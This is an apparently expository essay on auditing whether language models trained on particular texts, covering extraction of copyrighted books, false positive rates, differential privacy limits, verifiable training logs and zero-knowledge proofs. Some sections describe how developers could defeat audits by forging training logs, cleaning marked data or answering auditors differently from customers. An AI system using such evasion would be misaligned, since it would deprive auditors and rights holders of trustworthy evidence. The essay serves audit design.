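Suppose a model that was not trained on a text would give each token in the text the same probability. The chance that the model produces the whole text in one try is that probability raised to the power of the number of tokens.

| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | $10^{-6}$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | $6 \times 10^{-61}$ |
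| 0.5 | 0.001 | $9 \times 10^{-16}$ | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

At 50 tokens, the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than $10^{27}$. The last row might describe a copyright notice or a standard contract clause. An auditor who tried 1,000 such passages would expect about five 50-token matches from a model that was not trained on them. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as its assumption about what such a model would write, and the auditor has no copy of the model trained without the passages to test that assumption.

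The alternative is to measure how often the model matches known non-members by coincidence. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 from 2024, after its cutoff. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the 2024 passages, the latter being the false positive rate. For completions of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single match, on text that had probably been in the training data after all.

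If we treat the comparison as a conformal test, a 50-token match has a p-value of 2/5,001, or about 0.0004, and a 10-token match has a p-value of about 0.018. The true false positive rates could be higher, as with any comparison across a cutoff date.

Extraction research usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes the use of shorter matches in a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned commercial models. The study gave each model detailed summaries of a book's passages, generated 100 outputs per summary and counted matches of as few as five words. A model could produce many such matches by rearranging words from the summary.

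Cooper notes that in 24 of the study's 243 results, 20–51% of a book counts as "covered" even though no output contains a match longer than 20 words from the passage it was meant to reproduce. The study didn't run the same procedure on books published after training, so nobody knows how much of the coverage is coincidence. Some of the study's other matches ran to hundreds of words and are much better evidence. The distinction matters because prospective plaintiffs have told Cooper they want to cite the study.

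Counting near-copies as matches also makes coincidental matches more likely. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore includes held-out text as a control wherever possible.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured extraction for 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A passage counted as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one extractable passage.

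Most of the books had less than 2% coverage, even in Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most. But that model's coverage was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% for *The Alchemist*. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 4% and 6% in two models of similar size from other developers. Longer prompts also increased coverage. For *Beloved*, it rose in Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

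They also generated almost all of the Harry Potter book from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", adding only the chapter headings when the model stopped. The result's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

Books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained, served as a control. In the one control book for which detailed figures are given, no passage had a probability above $10^{-15}$, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The threshold of 0.1% is a trillion times higher, so coincidence is a very poor explanation for the Harry Potter result.

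These experiments used the models' token probabilities. An auditor with only text would see much less, as later results for *The Da Vinci Code* show. In the 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for passages from that book with those for passages from a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the older book, though the comparison uses only one newer book and so gives no false positive rate. Only 12.3% of the older book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 tries per passage. At the lowest probabilities that counted as memorized, seeing a passage once would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries.

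### When a model counts as a copy

Besides showing that a developer used a work, extraction can matter in court because it may show that the model itself contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information that only *might* produce a work is a copy of it. They predict that US courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this an unsatisfying policy.

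Courts outside the US have disagreed about whether a model is or contains a copy of a work. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the images in dispute. US courts had not yet faced the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

Under their approach, evidence that a model was trained on a text is not always evidence that it contains a copy. A passage with a probability of $10^{-12}$ could be strong evidence that a developer used a book, if comparable unseen passages have probabilities near $10^{-20}$. But nobody could extract the passage in practice, so the model would probably not count as containing a copy. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes the related criticism that many extraction studies do not distinguish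 memorization, a technical property, from copying, a legal one.

### Other explanations for a match

A long match shows that the model had access to the words, but not where the developer got them. Cooper and colleagues tested whether Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce text from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced four passages, all widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. An auditor should therefore search the web for each matching passage and give the most weight to those that appear nowhere else.

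A commercial service may also search the web before it answers, so it can reproduce an article that its model never saw in training. Turning search off helps if the service allows it, but an outsider can't confirm that nothing else supplies text to the model. An auditor can check for this by requesting public articles from after the training cutoff. If the service reproduces those too, it is probably fetching them. Unpublished drafts wouldn't work for this check, because the service couldn't find them online.

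Failing to extract a text is not evidence that the developer left it out of the training data. The service may block quotations of copyrighted work, the auditor may have chosen the wrong prompt, or the model may have learned too little from the text to reproduce it. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 failed to reproduce the 50-token continuation for more than 99% of the passages that were in its training data.

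## What a query-only audit cannot prove, and what further access adds

Developers accused of using a work often want to show that they did not, but an audit that finds nothing is usually weak evidence for that claim.

### What a negative result is worth

The more power a test has, the more a negative result should lower an auditor's estimate of the probability that a document was used. Suppose the auditor starts at 50%. In the OLMo experiment, a test with a 1% false positive rate detected 3.8% of the documents that researchers had inserted once. The result was therefore negative for 96.2% of used documents and 99% of unused ones, so a negative result lowers the probability of use only to 49.3%. On the model fine-tuned on medical records, a test with a 5% false positive rate detected 82.1% of training-set members, so a negative result would lower the probability to about 16%.

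An outside auditor can't calculate the statistical power of these tests, because it depends on details that developers rarely disclose, such as how many copies of a document the training data contained. An auditor who uses a power figure from an open model assumes that the commercial model learned as much from each document as the open model did.

### A ceiling on power

A developer can also train in a way that guarantees low power. *Differential privacy* is a property of a training procedure that limits how much any one training example can affect the result. Take two datasets, $D_1$ with the example and $D_0$ without it. For every set $S$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

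$$\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D_0) \in S] + \delta,$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. Now let $S$ be the set of models for which an audit would accuse the developer. The probability on the left is then the audit's power, and the one on the right is its false positive rate under the coin-toss hypothesis, so

$$\text{power} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

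With $\varepsilon = 1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a 1% false positive rate, the power is at most $2.72 \times 1\%$, or about 2.7%. No test can exceed this limit, even with a better score, more queries or full access to the weights. An auditor who initially put the probability of use at 50% should still put it at 49.6% or more after a negative result.

A developer could therefore train on a disputed document and be almost certain to pass the audit. A patient might accept this, because the same limit stops anyone else from learning that the patient's record was in the training data, but it doesn't help a novelist who wants to be paid.

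The limit loosens quickly for collections, because the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for $k$ examples. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a 1% false positive rate, the bound on power is 20% for three examples, 55% for four, and over 100% for five. A long document that the developer splits into several training examples counts as a collection, as does a short one with several copies.

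If the developer trained without differential privacy, that upper limit on power does not apply. The power could still be low, so the auditor has to measure it.

### Known members as a second calibration set

To certify absence, an auditor has to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the developer did use the document. As in FTD, the method for listing clean benchmark questions, this requires a calibration set of known members. If $s_0$ is the disputed document's score and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of $n$ known members, the p-value is

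$$p_{\text{in}} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s_0\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose only one of 99 known members scores as low as the disputed document. Then $p_{\text{in}}$ is 0.02. If the developer had used the document and it were exchangeable with the known members, a score this low would occur at most 2% of the time.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, show how to combine this p-value with the usual one to decide whether a text carries a particular AI provider's watermark. They compute one p-value from texts with the watermark and another from texts without it, and set a separate error level for each. They then keep every label whose p-value is above its level. The resulting set of labels is called *label-conditional* because its error bound holds separately for each label.

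Applied to training data, with $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ as the limit on false accusations and $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ as the limit on false clearances, the method has four possible outcomes:

| Labels kept | Verdict | Error bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member only | Use supported | At most a share $\alpha_{\text{out}}$ of comparable unused documents get this verdict |
| Non-member only | Use not supported | At most a share $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ of comparable used documents get this verdict |
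| Both | Inconclusive | No claim |
| Neither | Inconclusive | No claim; the document may not be comparable with either calibration set |

Delbianco and colleagues consider false attribution the more serious error and recommend a stricter level for it. They use 1% for false attribution and 10% for false exclusion, which requires at least 99 known non-members and 9 known members.

When training leaves only a weak trace, most verdicts are inconclusive. Suppose that training raises a document's score by 0.2 standard deviations, scores are normally distributed and both calibration sets are very large. At the same levels, the auditor reaches no verdict on about 85% of unused documents and 88% of used ones. The auditor returns "use not supported" for 14% of unused documents and 10% of used ones, so this verdict is very weak evidence that a document was unused. If training raised the score by four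 standard deviations, the auditor would correctly clear 99% of unused documents and flag about 90% of used ones.

Delbianco and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated edits to watermarked text. As the share of replaced words rose from zero to 40%, "supported" verdicts fell from 87.7% to 3.3% of watermarked texts, while inconclusive verdicts rose from 12.3% to 87.9%. False exclusions stayed within the 10% limit.

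That limit held because the calibration texts had been edited as much as the test texts. Comparing edited texts with unedited ones instead raised false exclusions from about 10% to between 80% and 99.8%. A training-data audit could fail the same way if the known members were bestsellers with thousands of copies on the web. An obscure article that the developer used once would score far below them, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it was not used.

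Suitable known members are also harder to find than watermarked texts, which a provider can generate at will. An outsider has to rely on documents the developer admits to using, or on presumed members, as FTD does. A developer that wants to clear its name could supply a random sample of its training data, but the auditor would have to trust that the sample was random. If the developer supplied only the documents the model had memorized best, many other documents used in training would look unused.

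### Different data, nearly the same weights

A developer could instead offer its training records as proof that a document was absent. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed why such records may not settle the question. They asked how a developer could prove that it had carried out machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after a deletion request.

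At each training step, the developer takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one the change in the weights that would reduce its loss, and applies the average change. A training log records the weights before each step and the batch used. A verifier can repeat any step and check that the result matches the next recorded weights within some tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different result.

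A developer who wants to hide an example could replace each batch that contains it in the training log with another batch that produces almost the same change in the weights. This is called *forging*. The recorded weights stay the same, but the log no longer includes the example.

Forging is possible because averages over large batches vary little. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the change that a single random example produces, summed over all the weights. For a batch of $b$ examples the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/b$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the average change lies at least $\tau$ from its mean with probability at most

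$$q = \frac{\sigma^2}{b\tau^2}.$$

If two batches both lie within $\tau$ of the mean, they are within $2\tau$ of each other. A developer who can choose among $n$ independently drawn replacement batches therefore succeeds at a given step with probability at least $(1-q)(1-q^n)$. If $\sigma = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.01$ and each batch has 10,000 examples, then $q = 0.01$ and the developer succeeds about 99% of the time. For any fixed tolerance, the probability of success approaches 1 as the batches grow.

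Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. They searched the remaining training images for replacement batches, and the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by less than $10^{-4}$, or about $10^{-6}$ with large enough batches. They concluded that neither a model's weights nor the sequence of weights in its log can prove that the developer removed an example. A developer can support only the claim that it ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can check that procedure.

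Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used forging as a defense against claims that a model was trained on a particular image. They produced training logs that omitted the disputed image, and reported valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in the digit dataset MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed for outliers, which have no good substitutes. They argue that an accuser can't use a membership inference result in court, because the developer can show that it could have obtained the same model without the image.

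### How well forged logs survive checking

Later work disputes how convincing these logs are. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the recorded weights at a step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every step sampled in the experiments. In a talk of the same title, Baluta presented the work as a way for courts to resolve copyright disputes over training data. However, the result applies to exact matches, and a verifier who recomputes a step on different hardware can't require the weights to match exactly.

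*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged training steps with those from an honest verifier repeating a step, using four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. In the standard 32-bit number format, honest errors were at most about $10^{-6}$. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones.

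Replacing a single example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. The errors from these replacements ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. With bfloat16, a less precise format that speeds up training, some forged steps had errors no larger than honest ones. But a forger has to replace the example every time it occurs in training, and the replacements worked poorly when the example still had a high loss. Suliman and colleagues conclude that the known attacks can't fool a verifier who has measured the honest error accurately.

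That measurement is difficult without the developer's hardware. For LeNet, recomputing a step on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of about $10^{-8}$, but an honest log from a different processor could be off by up to $10^{-6}$. A verifier who sets the tolerance at $10^{-8}$ would reject that honest log, but one who raises it to $10^{-6}$ might accept forged steps like the best ones Thudi and colleagues reported.

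Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, for several classes of model, only a tiny fraction of possible data points could replace a given one within a small tolerance. They argue that a forger would need unusual data, which a statistical check could flag. This supports strict tolerances, but a forger searches for substitutes instead of drawing them at random. The attacks above also used ordinary training images, though this produced larger errors, so a check for unusual data might not catch them.

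### What forging means for a p-value

Forging a training log doesn't invalidate the statistical tests in earlier sections. A log forged after the weights are known shows that other data could lead to nearly the same weights, but this doesn't change how often an audit would accuse a developer who didn't use the data in question.

Suppose an owner hides a random string in a web page, the string ranks first among 1,000 candidates, and the developer responds with a training log that omits the page. If the log is forged, the developer chose the batches it lists to reproduce weights that already depended on the string, so the p-value is still 0.001.

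Kong and colleagues' objection therefore applies to an accuser who claims certainty, but not to one who reports a valid error bound. Forging does make it impossible to determine the exact training set from the weights alone.

Forging also weakens any log that the developer could have written after training. A log can prove that data was not used only if the developer committed to the training data and its order before knowing what weights they would produce.

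### Developers who prepare for the audit

So far we have assumed that the developer answers queries honestly and trains on data without altering it. But a developer could give an auditor different answers from those it gives other users, or clean marked data before training. According to Huang, such cleaning can reduce detection while keeping the model useful.

Like accidental cleaning, these strategies lower the power of a marked-data audit without making its positive results less reliable. But they make a negative result even harder to interpret, because power measured on a cooperative developer's model is a poor guide to power on an evasive developer's model.

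In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) give a formal result on what an auditor must keep private in a fairness audit, which tests whether a system treats groups of people equally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of fair models and $\mathcal{H}_a$ the set of models the auditor would find believable for the task. A company passes if its answers are consistent with a model in both sets.

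By the theorem, a company that knows $\mathcal{H}_a$ can always pass if at least one model belongs to both sets. The proof is that the company can answer the auditor with such a model while still giving customers the unfair one. An auditor who judges a company's answers against a public dataset is vulnerable to this strategy, because the company can work out which answers will look believable.

A private dataset with known correct answers helps an auditor detect manipulation, because a company that changes its answers to look fair will tend to get more of them wrong. In experiments on census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the number of queries to 5,000, companies could still hide some difference in three of four cases. Their setting favors the company because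 it recognizes every audit query and sees them all before answering.

The theorem doesn't cover training-data audits, but the same reasoning applies. A developer that can recognize the audit's queries and knows which answers would lead to an accusation can give different answers. An auditor should therefore keep the disputed documents, the unpublished versions of marked data and the timing of the audit secret for as long as possible. Even with secrecy, the auditor needs more access or a proof to establish that the model answering the queries is the one customers use.

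### Inspection under a court order

A court can order a developer to let an expert search its training data. The search needs no calibration set, works for a single document and can support a finding of absence. The parties still have to agree on what counts as a match.

The finding covers only the data the developer hands over. The expert has to trust that this data is complete and that the developer trained the disputed model on it. The main protection against deception is the legal penalty for withholding evidence. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that third-party inspection is rarely practical because it requires costly expertise and security, exposes trade secrets and depends on finding someone both sides trust. A court can impose an inspector, but the cost and the risk to trade secrets remain.

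### Training logs that a verifier can check

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to connect the data to the model. The developer gives a trusted verifier its data, code and intermediate versions of the weights. The verifier then runs three kinds of check:

1. **The order of the data.** The developer must derive the random seed for the initial weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data does. Replacing one example afterwards would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't forge batches to fit weights it already has.
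2. **Recent memory.** A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen better than comparable held-out ones. The verifier checks that this advantage appears at the right point in the log for a sample of the data.
3. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats suspicious or randomly chosen segments of the training run and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

With a 1% sample of the data, the first two checks require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tested them mainly on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The memory check could detect that the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a segment.

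An accused developer, though, is more likely to have used data that the log leaves out. The memory check can't find such data because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Retraining can find it, but only if the verifier retrains a segment that used it. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so if the developer had added undisclosed data to one of them, retraining three at random would find it one time in six. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. The method is better at confirming that a developer used a dataset than at showing that the developer used nothing else.

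### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, uses such proofs. The developer first publishes *commitments* to its dataset and final weights, which are fingerprints that fix both without disclosing them. It then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Finally, a rights holder asks a question about the data, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

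In a copyright audit, a cryptographic proof can establish that no training item is too similar to the rights holder's work. It requires no calibration set and no sampling of segments. It depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the similarity measure the parties choose.

The experiments show that this is far from practical for a frontier model. Auditing a training set of 1,020 flower images cost $108, or about ten cents per image. At that rate, checking a billion items would cost about $100 million. The training proof was a separate expense, starting at $282 for a model within 1% of its ordinary accuracy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues needed between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, to prove one training step on one image for a standard small image classifier.

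The proof also covers only the committed training. ZKAudit allows a developer to start from a public pretrained model, and its image experiments measured fine-tuning. When training starts from a pretrained model, the proof doesn't rule out that a work was used in the pretraining.

Newer systems reduce the computation required by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model's responses to an authorized dataset without proving every training step. This could reassure a hospital that a model learned from approved records, but it is weaker evidence that the developer added no other data during the unproved steps. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning and adds defenses against two known forging methods.

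Proving the full training process still takes too much computation to be practical for language models of any serious size, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026). In their system, the developer instead commits to the finished model's weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on those texts. The computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. For the operations they measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second for texts of 512 tokens.

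| Remedy | What it can establish | What the accuser must still trust | Cost or scale so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court-ordered inspection | Presence or absence of a document in the data handed over | That the data is complete and trained this model | Expert time, and exposure of trade secrets to the inspector |
| Checkable training log (Choi and colleagues) | That the developer used most of the data it declared | That it made no small additions | 1.3% of training compute plus retraining; tested mainly at 124 million parameters |
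| Proof of training (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Presence or absence in all the committed data | Any pretrained model that the developer started from | $108 to audit 1,020 images, plus the proof of training |
| Proof of loss (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model's true loss on chosen texts | That customers use the committed model | 131 seconds for the measured operations at 13 billion parameters |

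A proof of loss would remove two of the main obstacles for a query-only auditor, though it doesn't reveal the training data. It gives the auditor the exact loss even if the commercial service returns only text, and it prevents the developer from inventing answers. The developer also can't adjust the model to the test texts, because it commits to the weights before seeing them.

An owner of marked data could therefore ask for the loss on the published version and on 999 unpublished ones, then rank them. If each version needed its own proof, this would take about 36 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model. A high rank for the published version would support an accusation as strongly as in any other marked-data audit.
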